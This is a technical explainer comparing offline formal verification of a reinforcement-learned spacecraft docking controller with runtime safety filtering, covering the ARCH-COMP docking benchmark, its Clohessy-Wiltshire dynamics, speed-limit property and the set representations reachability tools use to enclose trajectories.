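# Proving a neural spacecraft docking policy safe offline, compared with filtering its commands at run time

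## The docking task and two ways to guarantee safety

In spacecraft docking, one spacecraft, the deputy, approaches and joins a passive target, the chief, in orbit. Operators have usually flown these approaches with classical control methods and watched them closely. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to steer the deputy using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. These networks can dock well in simulation, but it is harder to determine whether a given network will ever break a safety rule. Engineers have two ways to deal with this problem. They can prove mathematically, before flight, that the network and the spacecraft together stay safe, or they can leave the network unproved and add a safety filter that checks its commands in flight and changes the dangerous ones.

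Much of this work uses a small set of test problems from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an overview of one of the laboratory's programmes, lists docking in a plane, docking in three dimensions, and docking by a satellite with fewer controls than directions of motion. The planar task later entered ARCH-COMP, a friendly annual competition in which research groups run their verification tools on the same problems, and it remains open there. Learned docking has also been tried outside simulation. According to Tech Briefs' *Motion in Space*, a Naval Research Laboratory team trained one of NASA's Astrobee free-flying robots to dock by itself in microgravity.

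### The last hundred metres

The approach begins with the deputy roughly a hundred metres from the chief. The state is the deputy's position and velocity relative to the chief, which is four numbers for motion in a plane and six in three dimensions. The chief is at the origin of the coordinate system, with one axis pointing away from the Earth and another along the chief's direction of travel. At each decision, the policy (the trained network) takes the state as input and outputs a thrust command for each axis.

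Both craft are circling the Earth, so a deputy with its thrusters off generally drifts relative to the chief. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a standard linear approximation, describe this drift and the effect of thrust on it. They hold as long as the chief's orbit is circular and the two craft are far closer to each other than to the Earth. Some drift paths are closed ellipses around the chief. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) treats these as parking orbits, where the deputy can stay indefinitely after a fault without burning fuel.

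The safety rule is a speed limit that tightens as the deputy approaches the chief. The limit is 0.2 m/s at the chief and rises linearly with distance, to about 0.4 m/s at a hundred metres. The thrusters are weak, so the deputy needs time and room to brake, and it has less room as it gets closer. A lower speed also gives more time to react if something fails near the chief. The caution is justified by the cost of building and launching a spacecraft, which Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) put in the hundreds of millions of dollars in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*.

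A deputy can be within the limit now and still be unsafe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but it cannot brake in time. Safety therefore depends on what the vehicle can still do as well as on where it is. The docking task is fairly forgiving in this respect. Dunlap and colleagues argued that a deputy at the limit always has some command available that keeps it within the limit, although they assumed a limit that rises twice as steeply with distance and thrust that can change at any instant. If their argument carries over, the danger is mostly that the policy will fail to give the right command.

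### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning starts from a network with more or less arbitrary behaviour and improves it by repetition. In the docking experiments of Hamilton and colleagues, the simulator placed a stationary deputy at a random point 100 to 150 metres from the chief. The network turned the state into a thrust, the simulator advanced the motion by one step, and a reward function scored the result. A learning algorithm collected many such steps and adjusted the network's weights so that commands leading to a higher total reward became more likely. With one of the two algorithms they used, training ran for about a million simulated steps per network. The reward was +1 for docking successfully and −1 for crashing (coming within 20 metres of the chief at more than 0.2 m/s), drifting out of bounds, or running out of time or fuel. Every step that brought the deputy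 closer added a small reward, and some versions subtracted at least 0.1 for each step in which it was going too fast.

A penalty of that kind discourages speeding but does not prevent it. With these numbers, a deputy that exceeds the permitted speed for two or three steps and then docks still finishes with a positive total. A larger penalty makes speeding rarer, but training still optimises an average over the episodes it samples. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the related problem of reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward through behaviour its designers did not intend. A policy can also fail in unfamiliar states. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system can enter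 a state unlike those in training, where the network gives a poor command that pushes the system still further from anything the training covered.

Testing in simulation catches some of this. Hamilton and colleagues ran each finished policy 100 times, which is reasonable for comparing training methods but weak evidence of safety. A policy that fails from 1% of starting states would still pass all 100 random trials about 37% of the time. For comparison, Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of one in a billion. More runs strengthen the evidence but can't prove safety, because the starting states form a continuum and any number of runs tests only isolated points in it. A good record also doesn't carry over to the next network, because training is partly random. Hamilton and colleagues found that networks trained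 in the same way from different random seeds could behave quite differently.

Odd behaviour in a trained docking network can be hard to find by sampling. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used a verification tool to examine an existing policy for the planar task. The tool returned a starting state about three quarters of a metre from the chief, with almost no velocity. From there, the policy steered the deputy steadily away from the chief and turned it back only after many steps. This behaviour was unintended, though it did not violate the speed limit.

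### What a proof has to cover

The proof concerns the closed loop of policy and spacecraft dynamics, in which the state determines the command and the command changes the state. A proof about the network alone would be of little use, because the same thrust can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. The policy reads the state at fixed intervals, once a second in the benchmark, and the thrust stays constant until the next reading, a scheme called sample-and-hold. The deputy keeps moving between readings, so a complete proof has to cover those times too.

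The proof also needs an initial set, which contains all the starting states the guarantee should cover, for instance every position in a certain square combined with every velocity in a certain range. The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from the initial set within a given time. If no reachable state breaks the speed limit, the policy is safe for every starting state in the initial set over that period.

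Computing the exact reachable set is infeasible in practice for a neural network in a loop with continuous motion. Verification tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. On a chart of speed against distance from the chief, the speed limit is a sloping line, and every state above it is forbidden. The reachable states form an irregular region, and the tool draws a loose outline around it. If the whole outline lies below the line, the policy is safe. If the outline crosses the line, the result is inconclusive, because the part above the line may or may not contain reachable states.

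In the competition reports, a tool returns "verified" when its outline stays clear of the forbidden region and "unknown" when the outline is too loose to decide. To return "falsified", it needs a real trajectory that breaks the rule. An ordinary simulation is not quite enough to establish one, because it computes the motion approximately. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool CORA handles this problem. CORA first simulates random runs and looks for a violation. If it finds one, it repeats that run with set-based analysis, because simulations "are not sound". If it finds none, it tries to verify the whole initial set.

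An "unknown" result therefore reflects the tool's precision, and the policy may still be perfectly safe. Sasaki and colleagues report that on the docking benchmark, CORA's simulated runs look stable while the computed set "explodes over time". The simulations suggest that the policy may well be safe, but they don't prove it. Testing that searches for violations has the same limitation. Manganaris and colleagues point out that it is good at exposing faults but guarantees nothing when it finds none.

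Everything so far concerns safety, which means that something forbidden never happens. Docking also requires liveness, which means that something good eventually happens, in this case that the deputy reaches the chief. Mandal and colleagues define a trajectory as safe if every state in it satisfies the safety rule, so a violation can always be detected after a finite time. They define a trajectory as satisfying liveness if at least one state in it is a goal state. A trajectory violates liveness only if it continues forever without reaching a goal state, so no finite stretch of flight can establish a violation.

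A deputy that coasts around the chief on one of the parking orbits, in the plane of the chief's orbit, stays within the speed limit forever but never docks. Proving that a policy is safe therefore doesn't show that it will dock. The proof may also cover only a limited time. If a tool shows that no state breaks the limit within 40 seconds, the policy could still break it later.

### Two remedies

Offline verification checks the trained network before flight. A successful proof shows that, when this network supplies the thrust, the deputy obeys the speed limit from every starting state in the initial set and at every time up to a chosen horizon. Some methods prove safety for all future time, and some also prove liveness. These include certificates, which are functions of the state whose properties imply safety or liveness, so the proof doesn't have to follow trajectories step by step. Most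 of the difficulty in all of these methods comes from having to account for a fixed network, often with tens of thousands of weights.

A runtime filter, also known as runtime assurance, sits between the policy and the thrusters. It passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces any other command with a safe backup or the nearest command that keeps the deputy safe. Engineers must now prove that, from every state in the filter's safe set, the deputy stays in that set under any sequence of commands from any controller, provided the filter determines the final command. Hobbs and colleagues stress that this proof does not depend on the network, so verifying the filter gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when the controller changes.

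The primary controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues open with an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016. An automatic system, fitted to the jets less than two years before, detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the terrain. This protection did not depend on verifying the student, which no one had done.

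The drawback of this generality is that the filter's guarantee covers only the rules built into it. If the only rule is a speed limit, the combined system could obey it forever without docking. Hobbs and colleagues present filtering as a way to raise confidence in safety, not as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. Both methods also rely on a model of the spacecraft. If the real thrusters or orbit differ enough from the equations, neither proof applies unless it already allows for such differences.

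The two methods differ in how much computing they require on board. Radiation damages ordinary processors, and those designed to withstand it tend to be old and slow. An offline proof is computed on the ground and adds no load on board, whereas a filter must produce an answer at every control step. Dunlap and colleagues timed filters on a related task, in which the deputy inspects the chief instead of docking with it. On a radiation-tolerant board, a network and a fast filter together typically needed about 0.15 milliseconds, far less than the 100 milliseconds or so that the team considered sufficient. A filter that used a slower kind of optimisation sometimes ran until the 60-second cut-off. The load looks manageable with the right filter, although they did not test a radiation-hardened processor, the class meant for the longest missions.

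Human supervision is also limited, and Dunlap and colleagues expect it to decrease as the number of spacecraft grows. This seems to favour the filter, which corrects unsafe commands without human help. An offline proof doesn't cover approaches that begin outside its initial set, so a policy without a filter has no backup in those cases.

Engineers may want to retrain a policy for a new mission, a different deputy mass or a better reward function, and each retraining produces a new network that the old proof does not cover. A filter's proof still holds when the network changes, though not necessarily when the spacecraft does. But a policy trained with a filter can come to depend on it. In one set of planar docking experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, policies trained with a filter docked successfully in 92% of evaluation runs with the filter on and in 34% with it off. Not every policy in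 their study became dependent, and those penalised during training for triggering the filter were less likely to do so.

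## The ARCH-COMP docking benchmark

The planar docking task became a shared test for offline verification in 2022, when it entered ARCH-COMP. The competition is part of a yearly workshop on verifying systems that combine continuous motion with digital control, and since 2019 it has had a category for neural networks used as controllers. The participating groups choose the problems in an open online forum and write up the results together, without ranking the tools. In *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022) describe the aim as giving a broad picture of what existing tools can do, and warn that the choice of problems involved compromises that may suit some tools better than others. The category tests the closed loop, unlike VNN-COMP, a separate competition that tests claims about networks in isolation.

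Docking was one of three problems added in 2022, which brought the category to ten. Each group ran its tool on its own machines that year, so the running times are hard to compare. Since 2023 the groups have submitted their tools for a repeatability check before writing the report, and Sasaki and colleagues ran all the 2026 tools on the same hardware. The docking problem did not change between the 2022 and 2026 reports, but the organisers widened the permitted ranges for the double pendulum and the airplane, and slightly shrank the set of starting states for the single pendulum.

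### Origin in a training environment

The docking task comes from software for training policies. Ravaioli, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) published a set of simulated air and space tasks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* because the field had no standard ones and many existing simulators lacked safety rules. They included software interfaces for runtime filters and intended the tasks as a basis for work on network verification. Researchers can therefore try both filtering and offline verification on the same docking problem.

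In the original task, as Mandal and colleagues describe it, the deputy has a starting radius of 150 metres and docks by entering a circle of radius 0.5 metres around the chief. The policy has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its inputs are the four numbers of the state, the deputy's current speed and the current speed limit. It is trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common method that keeps each update to the policy small. The reward resembles the one described earlier, but also has a term for delta-v, the total change in velocity that the thrusters produce, which measures fuel use.

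The same team's code library, *SafeRL*, gives the deputy one newton of thrust in either direction along each axis. For a 12 kg deputy, this works out to an acceleration of about 0.083 m/s², so cancelling a velocity of 0.28 m/s along one axis takes a little over three seconds of full thrust. The library includes a configuration for training a planar docking policy, and its example command stops training after 2,000 iterations. According to the documentation, the three-dimensional version "does not currently train to successful completion". This may be one reason the competition adopted the planar version, although neither competition report gives a reason.

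Other verification work uses parts of both the environment and the competition. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) combines the environment's reward functions with the competition's safety rule, but starts the deputy anywhere on a circle of radius 130 metres. Mandal and colleagues instead reduced the starting radius to 5 metres to make the problem simple enough for a proof.

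### The equations of motion

Let x be the deputy's distance from the chief in the direction away from the Earth, and y its distance along the chief's direction of travel. A dot over a symbol means a rate of change, so $\dot{x}$ is a velocity and $\ddot{x}$ an acceleration. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations for the planar task are

$$\ddot{x} = 3n^2x + 2n\dot{y} + \frac{F_x}{m}$$

$$\ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + \frac{F_y}{m}$$

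where F_x and F_y are the thrusts in newtons, m is the deputy's mass of 12 kg, and n is the chief's orbital rate of 0.001027 radians per second. At that rate, the chief circles the Earth once every 102 minutes or so (arithmetic).

The term $3n^2x$ pushes the deputy away from the chief's orbit. Gravity is weaker and the centrifugal effect is stronger on a deputy slightly higher than the chief, so it moves outwards, and a deputy slightly lower moves inwards. There is no matching term in y. A deputy at rest ahead of the chief, at the same height, is on the same orbit a little further along and stays there.

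The Coriolis terms $2n\dot{y}$ and $-2n\dot{x}$ arise because the coordinate axes rotate with the chief. They change the direction of the deputy's velocity but not its speed. For example, a deputy moving outwards gradually falls behind the chief, and one moving forwards rises. The last term in each equation is thrust divided by mass.

The thrusters are much stronger than the drift. Within the benchmark's starting states, the $3n^2x$ term is at most about 0.0003 m/s² and each Coriolis term at most about 0.0006 m/s², compared with 0.083 m/s² from a thruster at full power (arithmetic). The drift still matters over 40 seconds, because a deputy that starts at rest with x at 106 metres gains about 0.013 m/s in that time, which is more than the tightest safety margin in the benchmark.

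The orbital rate n also appears in the speed limit, which is 0.2 m/s plus 2n times the distance to the chief. By the equations of motion, a deputy on a closed ellipse centred on the chief, with its thrusters off, has a speed of exactly 2n times its distance when it crosses the x axis, and the ratio is lower elsewhere on the ellipse. These parking orbits therefore always stay at least 0.2 m/s below the limit.

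Because the equations are linear and the thrust is constant within each second, the motion from any state has an exact formula. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* treats the two thrusts as extra state variables that don't change during the second, so one fixed six-by-six matrix describes the motion. The spacecraft's motion is therefore easier to analyze than the neural network that controls it. Most of the other problems in the competition have nonlinear motion, and the quadrotor has twelve state variables, while docking has four.

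### The policy

The network is the harder part of the benchmark. The competition's policy keeps the two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Every neuron in them applies the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The policy reads the state once a second. It has about 68,000 weights, nearly all of them between the two hidden layers, while the quadrotor's network, with three layers of 64 neurons, has about 9,000. Both totals are calculated from the layer sizes.

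According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, this policy was trained using the procedure of Ravaioli and colleagues with two changes. The policy receives only position and velocity as input, and its thrust commands are limited by a smooth tanh function instead of a hard cut-off. The competition reports mention these changes without giving reasons for them, but both plausibly make verification easier.

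The first change removes the speed and the speed limit from the inputs. The policy loses no information, because position and velocity determine both. Hamilton and colleagues note that designers sometimes repeat information in the input to give it more importance, which was probably the purpose of the two extra numbers. But they make verification harder. Speed is the square root of a sum of squares, so the tool would have to enclose another nonlinear calculation before it reached the network. It would also have to track how the six inputs depend on each other. If it treated speed as independent, its outline would include impossible inputs, such as a deputy with a high speed and almost no velocity, and the network's commands for those inputs would make the outline looser.

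Mandal and colleagues dropped the same two inputs from their smaller problem for a different reason. They expected a policy that received the safety limit directly to be more likely to learn irregular trajectories, which would make it harder to prove that the deputy eventually docks.

The second change replaces hard clipping of thrust commands with a tanh function. Hard clipping leaves commands between −1 and 1 newton unchanged and sets anything outside that range to the nearer limit, so its curve has two sharp corners. Several reachability tools approximate the closed loop with polynomials derived from slopes, and a corner has no single slope. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe this difficulty for ReLU, a common activation function with one such corner, and the tool POLAR needs a special kind of polynomial to handle it. Tanh has no corners, and the hidden layers already use it, so a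 tool that can process those layers can process the output in the same way.

Tanh is still not the best choice for every tool. A tool that encloses curves between straight lines always loses some precision on tanh, which is curved almost everywhere, whereas hard clipping is exactly linear between its corners. Mandal and colleagues prepared their problem for tools that work with piecewise linear functions, and replaced tanh with ReLU.

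The original software scales the network's inputs and adjusts its outputs outside the network, but the competition's network file includes both steps as extra linear layers. JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking*, a version of the benchmark coded for that verification tool, lists hidden layers of 4, 256, 256 and 4 neurons, and the first and last of these do the scaling. The final tanh function then keeps each thrust strictly between −1 and 1 newton. The equations in the competition reports don't bound the thrust, so this limit comes from the network.

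### The safety property and the starting states

A tool has to show that the deputy obeys the speed limit at every moment for 40 seconds. If v is the deputy's speed relative to the chief and r its distance from the chief, the condition is

$$v \le 0.2 + 2nr$$

In the initial set, x and y each lie between 70 and 106 metres, and each velocity component lies between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. The set includes every combination of values within these ranges.

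In position, this is a square 36 metres wide. Its corners are between 99 and 150 metres from the chief, so it fits almost exactly into the ring between 100 and 150 metres where Hamilton and colleagues started their training runs. It covers only about 3% of that ring's area (arithmetic), all in one direction from the chief. The equations of motion are the same on the opposite side of the chief, with every sign reversed, but a trained network need not have that symmetry, so a proof for this square would not carry over to a deputy that starts below and behind the chief.

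Some starting states are very close to the speed limit. A deputy with both velocity components at 0.28 m/s has a speed of about 0.396 m/s, and the limit at the nearest corner is about 0.403 m/s. The limit is higher further out, so the margin there is larger. The table gives the arithmetic for three points on the diagonal of the square. The last column is the shortest time in which a deputy could reach the chief without exceeding the limit.

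| Starting position | Distance to chief | Speed limit | Highest starting speed | Margin | Shortest legal approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest corner (70, 70) | 99 m | 0.403 m/s | 0.396 m/s | 0.007 m/s | about 340 s |
| Centre (88, 88) | 124 m | 0.456 m/s | 0.396 m/s | 0.060 m/s | about 400 s |
| Farthest corner (106, 106) | 150 m | 0.508 m/s | 0.396 m/s | 0.112 m/s | about 450 s |

Every starting state is therefore within the limit. At 0.29 some would exceed it, which is probably why the organisers chose 0.28.

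The margin of 0.007 m/s means the policy has to act early in some cases. Suppose the deputy starts at the nearest corner, moves straight towards the chief at 0.396 m/s and leaves its thrusters off. Its speed hardly changes, but the limit falls as it gets closer, and the deputy breaks the rule after about 11 seconds (arithmetic). A policy that did nothing would therefore fail the benchmark. Obeying the rule from this corner requires braking at less than 0.001 m/s², and one thruster can deliver about a hundred times as much, so any reasonable braking policy should be able to do it.

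The same margin requires a verification tool to be precise. In its version of the benchmark, JuliaReach encloses each piece of the computed set in a box, then checks that the highest speed anywhere in the box is below the lowest limit anywhere in the box. At the start, the box for the whole initial set passes by 0.007 m/s. Until the policy has slowed the fastest starts, a box that extends about 0.005 m/s too far in each velocity component will cross the limit. Misjudging the thrust on each axis by about 0.06 newtons for one second, out of a range of 2 newtons, is enough to cause this (arithmetic). JuliaReach's published code uses a smaller initial set, with velocities within 0.14 m/s, which raises the margin at the nearest corner to about 0.205 m/s, nearly thirty times as much.

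### How much of the approach 40 seconds covers

The fastest legal approach is a straight line to the chief, flown exactly at the speed limit the whole way. The distance r then shrinks at a rate of 0.2 + 2nr, and solving that equation for a starting distance r₀ gives the time to reach the chief:

$$T = \frac{1}{2n}\ln\left(\frac{0.2+2nr_0}{0.2}\right)$$

From the nearest corner, T is about 340 seconds, so the benchmark's 40 seconds cover at most about an eighth of an approach. From the farthest corner, they cover less than a tenth. Real approaches would take longer, because a sensible policy stays somewhat below the limit and, if the deputy starts out moving in the wrong direction, has to slow it.

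A deputy that starts at the nearest corner and flies at the speed limit for 40 seconds is still more than 83 metres from the chief (arithmetic). The benchmark therefore never tests the part of the flight where a collision is possible and the speed limit is low, so even a complete proof would cover only the start of the approach. An engineer could extend the proof by using the states the deputy can reach after 40 seconds as a new initial set. Reaching the chief would take at least nine such 40-second stretches, and each would inherit any overestimate of the reachable states from the earlier ones.

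### What the benchmark leaves out

The property only requires the docking policy to obey the speed limit, not to dock. Several other problems in the competition, including the unicycle and the navigation task, require the system to reach a goal.

The model also treats the deputy as a point with no attitude (orientation), and its thrusters always line up with the x and y axes. Those axes turn once per orbit, so a real deputy would have to keep rotating to match them, and would also have to turn its docking port towards the chief. A pointing error would send part of the thrust in the wrong direction.

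The policy reads the exact position and velocity, and the thrusters deliver exactly the commanded force. Both simplifications matter near the limit. If one thruster stuck at full power in the direction of travel, a deputy that started at the nearest corner at top speed would exceed the limit after about an eighth of a second (by calculation). Reachability tools can account for bounded errors, and the competition's unicycle problem includes a small unknown disturbance, but the docking problem has none.

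The benchmark also omits motion out of the orbital plane. The added physics would be simple, because in the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations this motion is a separate oscillation that doesn't affect the other two directions. But the speed limit applies to the total speed in all three directions, and a three-dimensional policy would compute all three thrusts from the full state. A verification tool would therefore have to track six state variables together, through a network with more inputs and outputs.

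## How reachability tools enclose every trajectory

A reachability tool does something like a simulation, but it follows a whole set of states instead of a single one, and each of its operations returns an over-approximation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the loop that most tools for neural-network controllers share. On the docking benchmark, the tool performs these steps for each second of flight:

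1. Take the set of states in which the deputy may be at the start of the second. For the first second, this is the initial set.
2. Pass that set through the network to get a set containing every thrust the policy could command.
3. Apply the equations of motion for one second under all of those thrusts, which gives a set containing every state the deputy could pass through.
4. Check that set against the speed limit.
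5. Use the states at the end of the second as the starting set for the next one.

The tool repeats this 40 times. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a short argument that the result is sound. The first set is exact. If the set at one step contains every state the deputy could be in, and no operation drops a state, then the next set also contains every possible state. By induction, this holds for the whole flight.

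Errors accumulate for the same reason. Once the computed set includes a state that the deputy can never reach, the tool must compute the policy's response to that state and follow the motion from there, so excess states in the third second produce more excess states in the fourth.

### Passing a set of states through the network

The docking network alternates two operations. An affine layer computes weighted sums, $z = Wh + b$, where h is the previous layer's output vector, W is the weight matrix and b is a constant vector. Each neuron then applies tanh to its sum. A reachability tool needs a rule for passing a set through each operation, and the rules depend on how the tool represents sets.

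The simplest description is an interval for each number. If the input $h_j$ lies within $w_j$ of a central value $c_j$, then

$$\left|\,z_i - \Big(\sum_j W_{ij}c_j + b_i\Big)\right| \le \sum_j |W_{ij}|\,w_j$$

Tanh always increases, so it maps the interval [l, u] exactly onto [tanh(l), tanh(u)]. The affine layer makes the bounds loose, because the formula adds up absolute values as if every input could take its worst value at once. A neuron in the second hidden layer of the docking network has 256 inputs, which all depend on the same four numbers and so can't vary independently.

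A zonotope keeps part of that shared dependence. It is a set of the form

$$\Big\{\,c + \sum_j \alpha_j g_j \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_j \le 1\Big\}$$

where c is the centre and each generator $g_j$ is a direction in which the set extends. The factors $\alpha_j$ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. The benchmark's initial set is a zonotope with four factors, one for each coordinate. An affine layer changes c to $Wc + b$ and each generator to $Wg_j$, with no loss of precision. Several neurons can contain the same factor, so opposite contributions cancel when a later layer adds them.

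Tanh is curved, so the tool encloses it between two parallel lines. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the formulas for a neuron whose input lies between l and u:

$$\tanh(z) = \lambda z + \mu + \varepsilon\beta, \qquad -1 \le \beta \le 1$$

$$\lambda = \min\big(\tanh'(l),\, \tanh'(u)\big)$$

$$\mu = \tfrac12\big(\tanh u + \tanh l - \lambda(u+l)\big), \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac12\big(\tanh u - \tanh l - \lambda(u-l)\big)$$

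Here tanh′ is the slope of the curve, and β is a new factor that represents the unknown error. The docking network has 512 hidden neurons and two outputs, all of which use tanh, so this method adds 514 factors per control step and more than 20,000 over the flight. Tools must regularly merge generators to keep the sets manageable, and each merge enlarges the set slightly.

A network with two neurons shows the benefit. Let the input v lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

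$$u = \tanh(0.5v) - \tanh(0.4v)$$

The two terms nearly cancel, and the true output stays within ±0.082. Intervals bound the first neuron by ±0.462 and the second by ±0.380. Nothing in those bounds reflects that both neurons depend on v, so the output bound is ±0.842, about ten times too wide. The zonotope formulas give

$$\tanh(0.5v) = 0.393v + 0.069\beta_1, \qquad \tanh(0.4v) = 0.342v + 0.038\beta_2$$

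Subtracting one from the other leaves $0.051v + 0.069\beta_1 - 0.038\beta_2$, which lies within ±0.158. Most of the v term cancels, and the remaining excess comes mainly from the loose fit of the lines.

### Closer fits to the tanh curve

The tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow powers and products of the factors:

$$\Big\{\,c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) g_i + \sum_j \beta_j q_j \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_k, \beta_j \le 1\Big\}$$

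The exponents $E_{ki}$ are whole numbers, and the $q_j$ are ordinary generators with factors of their own. Such a set can have curved edges, which matters because a network usually bends a box of states into an irregular shape.

For each neuron, Kochdumper and colleagues fit a quadratic to ten points on the tanh curve, then measure the gap between the curve and the quadratic at closely spaced sample points. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, which limits how much the gap can change from one sample to the next. Adding that amount to the measured gap gives a bound that holds between the samples too. In the two-neuron example, the quadratic term vanishes because both input ranges are centred on zero, but the fit still finds a better slope than the zonotope formula, and the output bound shrinks to about ±0.10 (by calculation). However, each quadratic step adds many terms to the description of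 the set, so CORA has to simplify it between layers.

CROWN, a method from research on networks in isolation, bounds each neuron between two lines that need not be parallel. It then works backwards from the output. At each layer it substitutes the upper or the lower line according to the sign of the weight, until the thrust lies between two linear functions of the state s:

$$\underline{A}s + \underline{c} \;\le\; u \;\le\; \overline{A}s + \overline{c}$$

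In the example, suitable lines give an output bound of ±0.101 (by calculation).

Star sets resemble zonotopes, but their factors obey linear constraints, $C\alpha \le d$, instead of each having a fixed range. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools, one of which, NNV, uses star sets. Star sets can represent a ReLU network's output exactly if the tool splits the set wherever it crosses a corner of the ReLU function, but Kochdumper and colleagues note that the number of pieces can double with every neuron. The docking network uses tanh, which has no straight pieces, so star sets can't represent its output exactly, and NNV has to enclose the curve with extra constraints.

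A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and a remainder interval I. In POLAR-Express, the polynomial's variables are the coordinates of the initial state, $s_0$, so each neuron's output satisfies

$$h \in p(s_0) + I \quad \text{for every } s_0 \text{ in the initial set}$$

An affine layer multiplies both the polynomial p and the remainder by the weights. For tanh, the tool substitutes p into a polynomial approximation of the function and adds the approximation error to the remainder. With the third-degree approximation $z - z^3/3$, the two-neuron example becomes $0.1v - 0.020v^3$ with a remainder of ±0.005. Its range is ±0.085, only 3% wider than the true range.

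The polynomial tracks dependencies, but the remainder is still a plain interval, or a box in several dimensions. Multiplying a box by a matrix usually gives a tilted shape, and a new box drawn around that shape is larger than the shape itself. Repeating this at every layer produces the wrapping effect. POLAR-Express reduces it by multiplying the matrices together first and computing a box only at the end.

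More than one polynomial can approximate the curve, and the closest fit doesn't always leave the smallest remainder after substitution. Wang and colleagues compare two approximations of the sigmoid, another S-shaped function. The one with the smaller error by itself produces a remainder of about ±0.047 after substitution, compared with ±0.025 for the other. POLAR-Express therefore tries both kinds of polynomial and compares the results after substitution.

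A Taylor series also works poorly when a neuron's input range is wide. Around zero, the series for tanh converges only for inputs smaller than π/2 (about 1.57) in magnitude, and beyond that a higher degree makes the approximation worse. In a recent preprint, Xie and Alanwar prove a general version of this limit and replace the Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate the function over the whole range instead of around one point. This change alone let their tool prove some properties that it could not decide before. The docking benchmark may gain less, because CORA already fits its neurons over a range and POLAR-Express can do the same with Bernstein polynomials.

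### Moving the spacecraft for one second

The exact formula for the deputy's motion over one second has the form

$$s(t+1) = A\,s(t) + B\,u$$

The matrices A and B are the same at every step. A zonotope's image under this formula can be computed exactly, as it can under an affine layer.

Nonlinear motion is much harder to enclose than linear motion. Wang and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a nonlinear system reaches a given state, so a tool has to approximate the motion and add an error term at every step. In the docking loop, only the network has to be approximated this way.

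The speed limit also applies between readings. To cover the whole second, a tool computes a flowpipe, a chain of sets that each enclose the motion over a short time. Within one second, the deputy's position departs from a straight line between its start and end points by at most about a centimetre, and its velocity by at most about 0.00002 m/s (arithmetic). A tool can therefore join the sets at the start and end of the second and enlarge the result very slightly to tightly enclose all the motion in between.

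Some methods do not enclose the motion within each time step. Xie and Alanwar prove properties of a discrete map from one step to the next, and explain that a proof for continuous time would also need a bound on the map's error and an enclosure of the motion within each step. The map is exact for the docking equations, so only the enclosure is needed.

### Dependency loss

The exact set after one second pairs each state with the thrust that the policy π commands in that state. If a tool keeps only the set U of possible thrusts, it has to allow every pairing of a state in the set X with a thrust in U:

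$$\text{exact: } \{As + B\pi(s) : s \in X\} \qquad \text{range only: } \{As + Bu : s \in X,\ u \in U\}$$

The second set includes a deputy that is moving quickly away from the chief and receives the thrust meant for one moving quickly towards it. The policy would slow both deputies in the real system, but the wrong thrust speeds them up in the computed set.

In an invented single-axis example without orbital drift, the policy always brakes with a thrust of −3v newtons, where v is the velocity in m/s. The starting velocities run from −0.28 to 0.28 m/s, so the thrusts run from −0.84 to 0.84 newtons. For a 12 kg spacecraft, one second at that thrust removes a quarter of the velocity, so the true range shrinks to ±0.21 m/s. A tool that treats the thrust as independent of the velocity adds 0.84/12 = 0.07 m/s instead, and its range grows to ±0.35 m/s. If the tool writes the velocity as 0.28α and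 the thrust as −0.84α, with the same α between −1 and 1, the new velocity is 0.28α − 0.07α = 0.21α, which gives the exact range.

The error compounds because the wider range of velocities produces a wider range of thrusts in the next second. If the thrust can't exceed 1 newton, the computed range soon grows by 0.083 m/s every second and reaches ±3.6 m/s after 40 seconds (arithmetic). That is about nine times the speed limit at the nearest corner of the initial set. By then, the true velocity has fallen almost to zero.

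The thrust limit caps the growth. A tool given no information about the policy except that each thrust stays within 1 newton would place the deputy's x coordinate between roughly −10 and 187 metres after 40 seconds (arithmetic). A computed set nearly as wide as this range gives almost no information about how the policy behaves.

The benchmark allows far smaller errors. For a deputy that starts at the nearest corner at top speed, a thrust error of about 0.06 newtons on both axes for one second uses up the margin. The tolerable outward error is about 0.068 newtons if the deputy is moving directly away from the chief, because the speed limit rises during that second. The tolerable inward error is about 0.057 newtons if it is moving directly towards the chief, because the limit falls (arithmetic).

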